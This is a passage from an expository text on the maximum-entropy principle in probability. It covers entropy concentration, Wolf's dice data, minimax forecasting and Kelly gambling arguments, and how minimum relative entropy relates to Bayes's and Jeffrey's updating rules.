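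A single throw follows the same distribution. Nothing distinguishes the first throw from the rest, so its probability of showing a six, given the average of the whole sequence, equals the expected proportion of sixes in the sequence. Van Campenhout and Cover proved this *conditional limit theorem* in 1981, and Csiszár extended it in 1984. For a fair die one can check it by counting:

| First throw of a sequence averaging 4.5 | one | two | three | four | five | six |
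|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 throws | 0.0375 | 0.0750 | 0.1250 | 0.1875 | 0.2625 | 0.3125 |
| 10 throws | 0.0473 | 0.0770 | 0.1191 | 0.1755 | 0.2473 | 0.3338 |
| Maximum entropy (the limit) | 0.0544 | 0.0788 | 0.1142 | 0.1654 | 0.2398 | 0.3475 |

The player whose prior for scores of 1, 2 and 3 is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) can do the same. If ten independent games total 20 points, the probabilities for the first game's score are (0.331, 0.338, 0.331). As the number of games grows with the average score fixed at 2, they approach (0.339, 0.322, 0.339), the distribution with mean 2 that minimises relative entropy to the prior.

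Grünwald (2008), in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game*, strengthened both results. A long run of early throws, not only the first throw, behaves almost as if each came independently from the minimum relative entropy distribution, provided the run is a vanishing fraction of all the throws. Because the theorems start from a prior and condition on a fact about the data, some authors use them to reconcile the principle with Bayes's rule.

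### Wallis's version without an experiment

Many questions about probability do not concern repeated events. Jaynes therefore included in *Probability Theory* an argument based on a 1962 suggestion by Graham Wallis to count the ways of assigning probabilities rather than the ways throws could turn out.

Suppose the total probability of 1 is split into a large number $k$ of equal pieces, each worth $1/k$, and a blindfolded person tosses them into boxes, one for each outcome. Each piece is equally likely to land in any box. If the resulting probabilities don't agree with the information, the person empties the boxes and starts again. The most likely final distribution is the one that the pieces can form in the most ways while agreeing with the information. By the same calculation as before, it approaches the maximum-entropy distribution as $k$ grows.

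Here we choose $k$ ourselves, so we can make it as large as we like, and the limit is exact. The argument also applies to a single event, such as an election. But it assumes that blind tossing is the right way to generate candidate distributions, and the result depends heavily on this assumption, because tossing overwhelmingly favours nearly equal probabilities before any constraint is applied. With 1,000 pieces and a required expected score of 4.5, fewer than one attempt in $10^{77}$ would succeed.

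The answer depends on weighting each distribution by the number of ways to form it. Suppose that scores of 1, 2 and 3 must have an expected value of 2.5. The permitted distributions lie on a straight line from (0.25, 0, 0.75) to (0, 0.5, 0.5). Weighting them equally and averaging gives (0.125, 0.25, 0.625), whereas maximum entropy gives (0.116, 0.268, 0.616). Wallis's argument explains what the principle maximises without mentioning information or uncertainty, but someone who has no reason to toss pieces of probability into boxes may still ask why the result should guide their beliefs.

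### Mr A, Mr B and the missing constraint

Neither counting argument proves that a real die will show the maximum-entropy frequencies. Jaynes illustrated this with two observers of the same experiment. Mr A knows the expected values of two quantities, and Mr B knows those and a third. Mr B maximises entropy under one more constraint, so his distribution has no more entropy than Mr A's. Unless the extra information is redundant, the two make different predictions, and the results cannot match all of Mr A's. They may not match all of Mr B's either, since there may be further constraints that neither observer knows.

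In an example of Grünwald's, Mr A knows only that the average score is 4.5, while Mr B also knows that half of the throws are fours and half are fives. Over 1,000 throws Mr A expects about 54 ones and 347 sixes, but there will be none of either. Only about one in $10^{399}$ of the sequences that Mr A considers possible also satisfies Mr B's information. Even when nearly all sequences have some property, the mechanism that generates them may produce one of the exceptions.

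Jaynes therefore claimed only that the maximum-entropy distribution is overwhelmingly the most likely to be observed if the information includes *all* the constraints operating in the experiment. If the observed frequencies persistently differ from this distribution, the way they differ is a clue to the missing constraint.

The condition is weak, because any distribution $p$ without zeros has the greatest entropy among those with the same expected value of $\ln p_i$. One can therefore always find a constraint afterwards that would have given the right prediction. The claim is informative only when a few independently justified constraints account for the data.

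Jaynes's most ambitious example was quantum theory. By 1900, physicists knew that applying Gibbs's distribution to classical microstates gave wrong values for heat capacities and other thermal properties. Real systems always had less entropy than it predicted. On Jaynes's account, this put Gibbs in Mr A's position, and the missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels. Planck found it for radiation, Einstein and Debye for solids, and Bohr for isolated atoms. Jaynes concluded that the first clues to quantum theory had come from an apparently unsuccessful application of maximum entropy.

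An oscillating atom shows the size of the discrepancy. If its energy can take any value, as in classical mechanics, it contributes $k$ (Boltzmann's constant) to the heat capacity at every temperature. If its energy can change only in steps of $5kT$, the same exponential formula gives only $0.17k$.

The example supports Jaynes's view that a failed prediction can be valuable, but it is weaker evidence for maximum entropy in particular. Quantum theory changed the list of microstates rather than adding an expected value, and physicists could not tell from the failure alone whether the list, the constraint or the rule was wrong. A physicist who had derived Gibbs's distribution from the ergodic hypothesis would have faced the same discrepancy and could have drawn the same conclusion. As Jaynes acknowledged, Gibbs never clearly explained why one should minimise the function we now recognise as negative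 entropy.

### Wolf's dice

A better test comes from the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf, who rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times in the nineteenth century and recorded every result. Jaynes analysed the white die in 1978. *Wolf's Dice*, an online forum post, takes its data from Jaynes and uses them as an exercise in comparing hypotheses.

| White die | one | two | three | four | five | six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
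| Observed throws | 3246 | 3449 | 2897 | 2841 | 3635 | 3932 |
| Expected if fair | 3333 | 3333 | 3333 | 3333 | 3333 | 3333 |
| Expected with Jaynes's two constraints | 3287 | 3393 | 2823 | 2915 | 3731 | 3852 |

A fair die would show each face about 3,333 times, with a standard deviation of 53. The number of sixes was more than eleven standard deviations above that average.

Jaynes looked for physical defects that could explain the pattern. Hollowing out the spots of a die removes more material from the six face than from the one face, and the lighter side tends to land on top. Opposite faces differ by five spots (six and one), three spots (five and two) and one spot (four and three). This makes the average score the natural quantity to constrain, and Wolf's average was 3.5983 instead of 3.5. The other defect is in the shape, because it is easy to cut a cube square in two dimensions, but the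 length in the third may be slightly wrong. If the die was a little too long between the three and four faces, those faces would come up less often, and they came up in 28.7 per cent of throws instead of 33.3.

The concentration theorem gives a measure of fit, $2N\Delta H$. The last column of the next table shows the value that only 5 per cent of admissible sequences would exceed.

| Constraints used | $2N\Delta H$ | 95-per-cent limit |
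|---|---|---|
| None | 271 | 11.1 |
| Average score | 204 | 9.5 |
| Share of threes and fours | 72 | 9.5 |
| Both | 9.4 | 7.8 |

Together the two constraints remove almost all of the discrepancy. The remainder is still somewhat large, since only about 2.5 per cent of admissible sequences would have a bigger shortfall, and it may indicate a third, much smaller defect. Jaynes at first argued for five degrees of freedom instead of three, which would have made the remainder unremarkable, but he later called that argument "hastily concocted". While rechecking the calculation, he noticed by accident that $N\Delta H$ was always half of the chi-squared statistic for comparing observed and expected counts. This led him to the concentration theorem.

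The analysis is good evidence about the die but much weaker evidence that entropy is the right quantity to maximise, because other rules fit almost as well with the same two constraints. Minimising the sum of the squared probabilities gives a chi-squared statistic of 10.7, compared with 9.4 for maximum entropy. The two rules nearly agree when all the probabilities are close to 1/6, as they are here, so even 20,000 throws hardly distinguish between them.

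### From most sequences to one throw

Counting shows that nearly all the admissible sequences contain about 35 per cent sixes. This gives the probability of a six on a particular throw only if nothing known distinguishes that throw from the others in the sequence. A throw chosen blindly from those in the report meets this condition, but Jaynes's die problem concerns the *next* throw, which is not among them.

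If every sequence of 1,001 throws has equal weight, the 1,001st throw is independent of the first thousand, so the probability that it will be a six is 1/6 whatever their average. To get 0.347 from the conditional limit theorem, one must assume that throw belongs to a longer sequence whose average is also 4.5, which the reported average does not establish.

Most people who heard that a thousand throws of a die had averaged 4.5 would conclude that the die was loaded. A fair die would produce an average that high less than once in $10^{77}$ attempts. Weighting all sequences equally amounts to being certain that the die is fair, so anyone who concludes that it is loaded has to weight them differently.

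Suppose every possible bias of the die is equally probable at the start, as *Wolf's Dice* assumes for its biased die. Every set of counts is then equally probable, however many sequences produce it, so the frequencies that can arise in the most ways are no longer favoured. In a sequence averaging 4.5, the share of sixes could be anything from 0 to 0.7, and it does not cluster around one value as the sequence grows. The probabilities for the next throw, from one to six, approach 0.062, 0.078, 0.103, 0.153, 0.261 and 0.342. These differ only a little from the maximum-entropy probabilities, but they rest on a different assumption about which sequences are likely.

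A prior is *exchangeable* if it gives the same probability to sequences that differ only in order, as both of these priors do. Seidenfeld argued in 1986 that no exchangeable prior reproduces Jaynes's predictions for the die, though some come close when the sequence is long. Someone certain that each face is more probable than the one below it by the same unknown ratio would learn that ratio from the average and end up near Jaynes's figures. This person already believes a definite physical hypothesis, that the die's bias depends on the score exactly as the exponential formula describes. That hypothesis serves the same purpose as Jaynes's condition that the information include every constraint at work.

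In 1968 Jaynes gave a reason for weighting sequences equally by applying maximum entropy to whole sequences instead of single throws. With no information, every sequence is equally probable. If we know only the expected number of successes in $N$ trials, the maximum-entropy distribution over all $2^N$ sequences makes the trials independent, each with the same probability of success. If we knew how often one result follows another, we would get a chain in which each result depends on the previous one. On this view, independence expresses a lack of information about correlations, so it is not an extra assumption.

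The derivation is correct, but it cannot justify the principle to someone who doubts it, because it uses maximum entropy to obtain the weights that the counting argument needs. Laplace's principle of insufficient reason would give the same weights, but they would then depend on how one lists the cases.

In physics, a century of successful predictions independently supports giving equal weights to joint states with the same total energy. If a large number of atoms share a fixed total energy and all their possible joint states are equally probable, the conditional limit theorem gives a single atom Gibbs's canonical distribution. Here the atom belongs to the collection whose total energy we know, so the difficulty about the next throw does not arise.

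## The argument from the worst case

Counting sequences gives a forecast for the next throw only if the forecaster already has a view about which sequences are likely. A forecaster without such a view can instead choose the forecast whose worst possible result is least bad.

### The forecasting game

Suppose you must announce probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_6$ for the next throw of a die whose expected score is 4.5. An opponent then picks the true probabilities $t_1, \dots, t_6$, which can be any that have this expected score. Someone throws the die, and you pay the logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability you gave to the face that came up. Your expected payment is

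$$L(t, p) = -\sum_i t_i \ln p_i .$$

You want the *minimax* forecast, the one whose largest possible expected payment is smallest. *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) shows that this forecast is the maximum-entropy distribution. Flemming Topsøe had described the connection in 1979, but it attracted little attention.

The table gives the expected payment for three forecasts, depending on what the opponent picks. The "straight-line" forecast, (0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252, 0.310), minimises the sum of the squared probabilities.

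| Forecast | Truth: 0.3 on one, 0.7 on six | Truth: 1/2 each on four and five | Truth: maximum-entropy distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 1.614 | 1.614 | 1.614 |
| Straight line | 1.942 | 1.505 | 1.635 |
| 1/6 on every face | 1.792 | 1.792 | 1.792 |

The straight-line forecast does better than maximum entropy if the die shows only fours and fives. It does much worse if ones come up three times in ten, because it gives them a probability of only 0.024.

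The maximum-entropy forecast has the same expected surprise in every column because the surprise of face $i$, about $3.283 - 0.371\,i$, is linear in the score. Every permitted true distribution has an expected score of 4.5, so the expected surprise is always the forecast's own entropy, 1.6136. Grünwald and Dawid call a forecast with this property an *equaliser*.

A constant expected loss is not enough to make a forecast the safest, since the forecast that gives every face 1/6 also has one. By Gibbs' inequality, if the opponent picks the maximum-entropy distribution as the truth, any other forecast has an expected loss above 1.6136. So every other forecast has a worst case above 1.6136, while the worst case of the maximum-entropy forecast is 1.6136.

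The theorem also says that announcing first is no disadvantage. If the opponent had to reveal $t$ before you spoke, you would announce $t$ itself and pay its entropy, $H(t)$. The opponent would therefore choose the permitted distribution with the most entropy. Either way, the expected payment is the same:

$$\min_p \max_t L(t,p) \;=\; \max_t \min_p L(t,p) \;=\; \max_t H(t) .$$

You are free to announce probabilities that don't meet the constraint, but the safest forecast turns out to meet it anyway.

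The equation can fail if the set of permitted distributions is not convex. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald 2013) gives an example in which the probability of an event is known to be either 0.1 or 0.95. Maximum entropy picks 0.1, because 0.1 is closer to 1/2. If the true value is 0.95, this forecast has an expected loss of 2.19. The minimax forecast is 0.5, which has an expected loss of 0.69 in either case. The worst-case argument here counts against maximising entropy over the permitted distributions, and Grünwald thinks 0.5 is the more reasonable forecast.

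### Gamblers and codes

The game is artificial, but some real activities have the same pay-offs. Grünwald's main example is a gambler who reinvests all winnings. Suppose a ticket on any face of the die costs one unit and pays six if that face comes up. The gambler puts a fraction $p_i$ of the capital on face $i$, so the capital is multiplied by $6p_i$ when face $i$ comes up.

Putting everything on the likeliest face maximises expected winnings in a single round, but a gambler who did this repeatedly would sooner or later lose everything. Over many rounds the capital is a product of factors, so its logarithm is a sum, and the long-run growth rate is the expected value of $\ln(6p_i)$. Betting to maximise this rate is known as *Kelly gambling*. With the maximum-entropy probabilities the growth rate is 1.792 − 1.614 = 0.178, or about 20 per cent a throw, for any true distribution with an expected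 score of 4.5. With the straight-line probabilities the gambler could lose 14 per cent a throw in the long run.

Logarithmic loss also arises in coding. An efficient code gives an outcome of probability $p$ about $-\log_2 p$ binary digits, so the expected loss is proportional to the average length of a message. Someone who must transmit the results of many throws, knowing only that the expected score is 4.5, can build a code guaranteed to use about 2.33 digits a throw on average, and no other code has a better guarantee.

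These examples give someone who reinvests winnings or compresses data a clear reason to use the maximum-entropy distribution. They don't apply to someone who bets a small fixed stake once.

### Payment relative to a reference forecast

If you have a prior $q$, the corresponding game scores your forecast $p$ against $q$. When outcome $i$ occurs, you lose $-\ln p_i$ and receive $-\ln q_i$, so your gain is $\ln(p_i/q_i)$. The forecast that minimises relative entropy from $q$ has the greatest guaranteed expected gain. The proof is the same as before, because $\ln(p_i/q_i)$ is again linear in the constrained quantity for this forecast.

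The player whose prior for scores of 1, 2 and 3 was (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) learns that the expected score is 2. A bookmaker who still relies on the prior offers odds that multiply a stake by 2, 3.33 or 5. If the player divides the capital according to the minimum relative entropy distribution, (0.339, 0.322, 0.339), the three scores multiply it by 0.678, 1.072 and 1.696. The expected logarithm of this multiplier is 0.0699 whether every game ends in a 2 or half the games end in a 1 and half in a 3. The capital therefore grows by about 7 per cent a game in the long run under any permitted distribution. Dividing it equally among the three scores guarantees only about 5 per cent a game.

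The prior enters this argument through the odds, not through the player's beliefs. If the player faces plain logarithmic loss instead, the safest forecast is 1/3 for each score, whatever the prior. Grünwald and Dawid point out that changing the reference forecast generally changes both the entropy and the safest choice. So the argument supports minimising relative entropy only for people who have a reason to measure their success against their old beliefs. A bettor facing a bookmaker who holds those beliefs has such a reason, but it is less obvious that everyone else does.

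### Other scores have other entropies

Grünwald and Dawid extend the theorem to other kinds of loss. For any decision problem, they define the generalised entropy of a distribution as the smallest expected loss of someone who knows that the distribution is true. When the loss is the logarithmic score, this is Shannon's entropy. Under fairly general conditions, the safest action is the best response to the permitted distribution with the greatest generalised entropy.

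With the quadratic score, the loss when face $i$ comes up is $1 - 2p_i + \sum_j p_j^2$. Announcing the true distribution gives an expected loss of $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$, so maximising this score's entropy means minimising the sum of squares. To make the loss linear in $i$, the probabilities must also be linear in $i$, which gives the straight-line forecast. Its expected loss for the die is 0.776 against every permitted distribution. The maximum-entropy forecast has an expected loss of 0.823 if the die shows only fours and fives.

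The two forecasts have exchanged places, so the worst-case argument favours neither without a reason to prefer one loss function. It also doesn't rule out the zeros that the sum-of-squares rule produces when the expected score is high. For an expected score of 5, that rule gives a one and a two no probability, yet its expected quadratic loss is never above 0.7. If the true probabilities are 0.2 for a one and 0.8 for a six, the expected loss is 0.66.

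The safest action can be sensible even when the matching distribution is not a sensible belief. In one such problem, you guess the score of the die, and the penalty is the squared difference between your guess and the result. The entropy for this problem is the variance. With an expected score of 4.5, the greatest possible variance is 5.25, reached by putting probability 0.3 on one and 0.7 on six. The safest guess is 4.5, which is reasonable, but nobody should conclude from the expected score that the middle four faces are impossible.

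Grünwald therefore suggests treating the maximum-entropy distribution as a strategy for a particular game, which may be useful even if the distribution is wrong about the world. Given the constraint, its predictions of its own expected logarithmic loss and of the expected value of anything that is a fixed amount plus a multiple of the score are certain to be right. Some other predictions have no such guarantee. The distribution gives a six a probability of 0.347, but the true value could be anything from 0 to 0.7, so someone who pays 30 pence for a ticket that returns a pound on a six might lose every time.

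### Why logarithmic loss?

The objective Bayesian Jon Williamson uses the argument to justify degrees of belief in general, and so needs a loss function for people who don't yet know what decisions they will face. Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, proposes four conditions on the loss that such a person should expect from their degree of belief in a proposition that turns out to be true:

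- Full belief in the truth brings no loss.
- The loss rises as the degree of belief falls.
- The loss depends only on the degree of belief in that proposition, not in others.
- Losses on independent matters add up.

Williamson and Jürgen Landes proved that only $-k\ln B$ meets all four, where $B$ is the degree of belief and $k$ is a positive constant. The requirement that losses add up rules out most alternatives. For example, $(1-B)^2$ meets the other three conditions but fails this one. Someone who gives each of two independent coins probability 1/2 of landing heads, and sees two heads, loses 0.25 on each coin, or 0.5 in total. The loss on the joint proposition "both land heads", which has probability 1/4, is $0.75^2 = 0.5625$. With $k=1$, the logarithmic loss is $\ln 2 + \ln 2 = \ln 4 \approx 1.386$ either way.

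The condition that losses be additive plays the same role as Shannon's additivity and Shore and Johnson's system independence, and it is open to a similar doubt. Actual losses often aren't additive. Two misjudgements about unrelated matters might ruin a business that could survive either one alone. Williamson can answer that additivity is only a default for people who know nothing about their future decisions. That default is reasonable, but it is itself a choice made in ignorance, and people usually know something about the decisions ahead of them.

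Williamson's argument goes further than the forecasting game. Minimising the greatest expected loss implies, without assuming it, that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and must agree with the evidence about physical probabilities, known as *chances*. *Justifying Objective Bayesianism on Predicate Languages* (Landes and Williamson, 2015) extends this approach to languages that can express infinitely many possibilities.

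This argument leads to a slightly different principle from Jaynes's, because Williamson counts losses on every proposition, such as "the score is 1 or 2", and not only on the individual outcomes. The quantity to maximise is then a *generalised entropy*, a weighted sum of the Shannon entropies of all the ways of dividing the outcomes into groups. If the possible scores are 1, 2 and 3 and their expected value is 2.5, maximising this with equal weights gives the probabilities (0.1085, 0.2830, 0.6085), whereas maximum entropy gives (0.1162, 0.2676, 0.6162). We can get as close as we like to Jaynes's answer by putting nearly all the weight on the division into single outcomes, but the four conditions don't require this. If there is no evidence, or the evidence permits equal probabilities, both methods give equal probabilities.

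### Why the worst case?

A die's bias is not chosen to maximise the forecaster's loss. Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether people should guard against the worst case, and note that minimax methods have problems. The obvious alternative is to minimise the expected loss, averaged over all the distributions that might be true.

This requires a weight for each permitted distribution. With equal weights, the best forecast is the average of all the permitted distributions, the *centre of mass* of the set. *Invariant Equivocation* identifies this as the rule behind the philosopher Masterton's rival to Williamson's account. For the die, it gives the same probabilities as starting with every bias equally probable and then seeing a long run that averages 4.5. Its expected payment averages 1.610 over the permitted distributions, slightly less than the 1.614 of maximum entropy, but rises to 1.676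 if the die actually lands on four three-quarters of the time and on six otherwise.

In this example the guarantee adds less than 0.004 to the average loss, but it can add much more. If the probability of an event is either 0.1 or 0.95, and someone has good reason to think 0.1 nine times as likely, the average is 0.185. Announcing 0.5 would then ignore useful information to protect against an unlikely case. The worst-case rule is most attractive when people have no basis for weighting the distributions. Equal weights are not neutral, because they depend on how one describes the distributions, just as the reference distribution depends on how one describes the outcomes.

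The worst case can also mean either the worst expected loss, as in Williamson's rule, or the worst actual result. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew used the second meaning in a 2016 argument for the principle of indifference, measuring the result by how inaccurate a person's beliefs turn out to be. Suppose we know only that a die has six faces. Any forecast other than the uniform one gives some face a probability below 1/6, and will be less accurate than the uniform forecast if that face comes up. This holds for both the quadratic and logarithmic scores, so the argument avoids the dispute about which to use.

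Pettigrew's rule does not extend easily to cases with evidence. If we learn that a die's expected score is 4.5, every face is still possible, so the forecast with the best worst-case result is still 1/6 for each face. If we require the forecast to agree with the evidence, the rule gives 0.1 to each face from one to five and 0.5 to six, which is far from the maximum-entropy answer.

*Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017) observes that Pettigrew's argument for indifference relies on a worst-case rule, while the arguments for other requirements on belief use different decision rules. A weaker rule rejects beliefs only if some alternative is more accurate whatever happens. According to Williamson, this weaker rule shows that degrees of belief should be probabilities, but apparently not that they should be equal. The case for indifference therefore depends on a particular attitude to risk.

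In *Learning is a Risky Business* (2017), Myrvold objects that this attitude makes it impossible to learn from experience. Someone who gives equal probability to every sequence of throws will still give a six probability 1/6 on the next throw after a thousand sixes in a row. In response, Pettigrew holds in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022) that rationality permits such beliefs, but he no longer claims that it requires them. This is a much weaker conclusion than that of the original argument, which was meant to single out one distribution.

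Williamson objects to Pettigrew's approach for a different reason. According to *evidentialism*, beliefs are rational, as far as the pursuit of truth goes, whenever they are compatible with the evidence. Someone with no evidence about a die could therefore give zero probability to rolling a one without being irrational in this sense. A requirement to spread belief equally must then rest on practical concerns, and Williamson prefers to read the worst-case argument as advice on avoiding loss. Beliefs can have practical value. For example, if a patient's evidence puts the chance of surviving cancer between 0.56 and 0.86, and confidence improves the chance, the patient has a practical reason to believe the higher figure.

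This interpretation avoids the conflict with evidentialism but makes the argument depend on which losses a person faces. A forecaster who faces only quadratic losses has a practical reason to prefer the straight-line probabilities, and evidentialism does not count against those probabilities, because they also agree with the reported average.

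## Agreement and conflict with Bayes's rule

All the arguments so far favour relative entropy over other quantities one could minimise, but many Bayesians see no need to minimise anything, because they already update their beliefs by conditioning. Conditioning, or Bayes's rule, drops the outcomes that the evidence excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If minimising relative entropy gave a different answer for the same prior and evidence, anyone who adopted it would have to give up conditioning.

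### Learning that an event occurred

The two rules agree whenever the new information is that some event $E$ occurred, provided that the prior $q$ gave $E$ a positive probability $q(E)$. The proof needs only the chain rule. Divide the outcomes into two cells, $E$ and everything else. The new distribution $p$ must give $E$ probability 1, so the other cell contributes nothing, and

$$D(p\|q) = \ln\frac{1}{q(E)} + D(p_{\cdot|E}\|q_{\cdot|E}) .$$

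The first term is the same for every permitted $p$. The second is zero if $p$ keeps the prior proportions within $E$, and positive otherwise. The only minimum is therefore the prior conditioned on $E$, with $p_i = q_i/q(E)$ for outcomes in $E$ and $p_i = 0$ for the rest. Its relative entropy from the prior is $-\ln q(E)$, the surprise of the event, so an unexpected event changes beliefs more than an expected one.

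For example, suppose that the player with the prior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for scores of 1, 2 and 3 hears only that the score was not 2. This event had a prior probability of 0.7, and dividing the priors for 1 and 3 by 0.7 gives the new probabilities (0.714, 0, 0.286), with a relative entropy of 0.357. The probabilities (0.5, 0, 0.5) are also consistent with what the player heard, but their relative entropy is higher, at 0.458.

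P. M. Williams published this result in 1980. Jaynes notes in *The Relation of Bayesian and Maximum Entropy Methods* (1988) that Rosenkrantz had observed the same mathematical fact in 1977.

Scientists mostly use Bayes's rule to learn about a hypothesis from data. The proof covers this case if each outcome specifies both the hypothesis and the data. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased, and a biased coin lands heads with probability 0.9. One toss then has four possible outcomes, each pairing a type of coin with heads or tails, and the event "the coin landed heads" contains two of them. Conditioning on that event raises the probability that the coin is biased from 0.5 to 0.45/0.70 = 0.643.

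Caticha and Giffin separate two steps in this calculation. *Bayes's theorem* is an identity that gives a probability of 0.643 for "biased, given heads" from the four prior probabilities. It holds before anyone tosses the coin and involves no updating. *Bayes's rule* is the further step of adopting 0.643 as your probability that the coin is biased once you have seen heads. The laws of probability alone do not require this step, because they only relate probabilities held at one time, but it can be derived from the principle of minimum relative entropy.

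### Learning new probabilities for a partition

Evidence can also be uncertain. If you glimpse the coin in poor light, you may end up with a probability of 0.8 that it landed heads without being able to name any event you learned for certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed his rule for such cases.

The forecast that put wet weather at 0.8 was information of the same form. It fixed the probabilities of the cells, and by the chain rule the relative entropy was then least when the proportions within each cell stayed the same. In general, if cell $c$ had the prior probability $Q_c$ and now has $P_c$, an outcome in it gets the probability

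$$p_i = P_c\,\frac{q_i}{Q_c},$$

which is Jeffrey's rule.

| Kind of coin and result | Prior | After seeing heads | After a glimpse that makes heads 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, heads | 0.25 | 0.357 | 0.286 |
| Fair, tails | 0.25 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Biased, heads | 0.45 | 0.643 | 0.514 |
| Biased, tails | 0.05 | 0 | 0.033 |
| Total for biased | 0.50 | 0.643 | 0.548 |

After the glimpse, a biased coin is still 1.8 times as probable as a fair one if the coin landed heads. The total probability of a biased coin rises only to 0.548, because there is a 0.2 chance that the coin landed tails, which would favour a fair one.

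### Seidenfeld's die

These proofs take the prior as given and impose only the new information. A difficulty arises when the prior itself came from a constraint. In Teddy Seidenfeld's example, someone knows only that a die's expected score is 3.5. Maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. The person then learns that the roll was odd, and conditioning gives one, three and five a probability of 1/3 each.

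The person could also maximise entropy again, requiring the score to be odd and its expected value to remain 3.5. The probabilities of one, three and five then rise by a constant ratio $x$ that satisfies $3x^2 - x - 5 = 0$, which gives $x = 1.468$ and the distribution (0.216, 0.318, 0.466). A five is now more than twice as probable as a one, although the only new information was that the score was odd.

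Both calculations are correct, and minimum relative entropy can produce either one. Starting from 1/6 for each face, it gives 1/3 for each odd face if the only constraint is that the roll was odd, and the lopsided distribution if the expected score must also stay at 3.5. Whether to keep the old constraint after learning that the roll was odd is a question of interpretation that neither formula settles.

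In most versions of the story the old constraint no longer applies. If 3.5 was the person's own expectation before the roll, it averaged 3 for odd rolls and 4 for even ones, and learning that the roll was odd replaces it with 3. If 3.5 is the die's long-run average, it also combines odd and even rolls, and does not fix the average of the odd rolls alone. The constraint still applies if it concerns odd rolls in particular, for instance if someone who already knows that the score is odd tells the person that its expected value is 3.5. It is then reasonable to favour the five.

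A bookmaker could exploit someone who planned to keep the constraint in the ordinary case. Before the roll, this person thinks 33.3 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays a pound on a five, if the sale is cancelled when the score is even. The bookmaker buys the ticket from them at that price and also makes an even-money bet, in which the person wins 6 pence if the score is odd and loses 6 pence if it is even. If the score is odd, the person now thinks the ticket is worth 46.6 pence, and the bookmaker sells it back to them at that price. They lose 13.3 pence on the ticket and win 6 pence on the bet, a net loss of 7.3 pence. If the score is even, the ticket sale is cancelled and they lose 6 pence on the bet.

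Bayesians have often used arguments of this kind, called *diachronic Dutch books*, to justify conditioning. Williamson, who thinks that the conflict counts against conditioning, rejects them because in some circumstances a bookmaker can guarantee that a person loses however they change their beliefs. This weakens the general argument, but it gives no reason to think a five likelier than a one after learning that the roll was odd.

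### The order of constraints

The order of two updates can also matter in the die example if each update enforces only the latest constraint. Imposing the expected score of 3.5 and then learning that the roll was odd gives each odd face a probability of 1/3. Learning that the roll was odd and then imposing the expected score gives faces 1, 3 and 5 probabilities of 0.216, 0.318 and 0.466, the same result as imposing both constraints at once.

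The results differ because a later update can change an expected value imposed earlier, but it cannot undo conditioning on an event. Once the even faces have probability zero, no later update can restore them. Events therefore *commute* with each other. For example, learning that a roll was odd and that it was below five leaves one and three with probability 1/2 each, in either order. Expected values generally do not commute with events or with other expected values.

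Jeffrey's rule also depends on the order of updates, so this dependence cannot be an objection to entropy alone. Suppose the coin's weight, considered separately from the toss, makes a biased coin exactly as probable as a fair one. If you update on the weight before the glimpse, it changes nothing, and you end with probabilities of 0.8 for heads and 0.548 for a biased coin. If you update on it after the glimpse, the probability of a biased coin falls back to 0.5, and that of heads drops to 0.785.

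Giffin and Caticha (2007), in *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, regard this dependence on order as a feature of the method. On their account, imposing a constraint means allowing every distribution that meets it and excluding all others. If distributions that violate the first constraint become acceptable when a second is introduced, the first is obsolete, and one updates on the second alone. Otherwise, one imposes both together.

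One example is a factory whose loaded dice vary, but on average are twice as likely to land on two as on five. A customer who buys one die and tosses it many times should update in sequence, first using the factory's average to set a prior for the die and then updating on the tosses, which take precedence because they concern the die itself. Giffin and Caticha argue that a quality-control engineer who wants to learn about the factory's whole output should instead impose the average and the data at the same time.

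The firm that makes coins is a simpler example. If the average chance of heads over all its coins is 0.8, three-quarters of the coins must be biased. Someone who buys one and gets four tails in a row should conclude that it is almost certainly fair, since updating in sequence gives a probability of 0.005 that it is biased. If the buyer kept insisting on an expected chance of heads of 0.8, that probability would stay at 0.75 however many tails came up. The buyer's tosses do not change the share of biased coins in the firm's whole output, which remains 0.75.

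### Jaynes's division of labour

Jaynes avoided the conflict by giving the two rules different tasks: maximum entropy assigns the prior, and Bayes's theorem then brings in the data. Jaynes illustrated this in 1968 with the impurity atom in a crystal, taking as the prior the distribution derived from the X-ray data, in which the expected value of $\cos(kx)$ is 0.3. He then supposed that an atom at site $x$ reflects a neutron with probability $\sin^2(kx)$. If the crystal reflects $r$ out of $n$ neutrons, the posterior probability of site $x$ is proportional to

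$$\exp\{0.63\cos(kx)\}\,\big[\sin^2(kx)\big]^r\big[\cos^2(kx)\big]^{n-r} .$$

The multiplier stays at 0.63 whatever the neutrons do, so the expected cosine must change. One reflected neutron lowers it from 0.30 to 0.155, and one that passes through raises it to 0.43. Weighted by the prior probabilities of these results, 0.48 and 0.52, the two new expected values average 0.30. The constraint was true of the physicist's beliefs before the experiment, and afterwards it remains true on average over the possible results.

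Keeping the expected cosine at 0.30 after one reflected neutron would require raising the multiplier from 0.63 to about 1.28. Jaynes had a good reason not to do this, because the X-ray average described many previous atoms, whereas the neutrons hit the atom being studied. The physicist is in the same position as the customer who bought one die.

The division of labour is less helpful when the physicist learns the average after the data. Suppose the physicist gets the neutron result first, when all sites are equally probable. One reflected neutron makes the probability of each site proportional to $\sin^2(kx)$, and the expected cosine is zero. If the physicist then imposes the X-ray average as a constraint, the expected cosine becomes 0.30, compared with 0.155 in the original order.

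The two results describe the same atom and differ only because the letters arrived in a different order, which is hard to defend. The physicist should start again, use the average to set up the prior, and then condition on the neutron. Giffin and Caticha argue that the same constraints convey different information in a different order, but this is true only if the order reflects what the constraints are about. Their own test of whether the old constraint is still valid is a better guide here. An average over many atoms does not constrain the final beliefs about one atom that someone has already examined.

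### One method or two

Jaynes continued to see the two methods as distinct. In 1988 he wrote of their "great conceptual differences" and equally great mathematical similarities, and thought that further progress in scientific inference would require some kind of unification.

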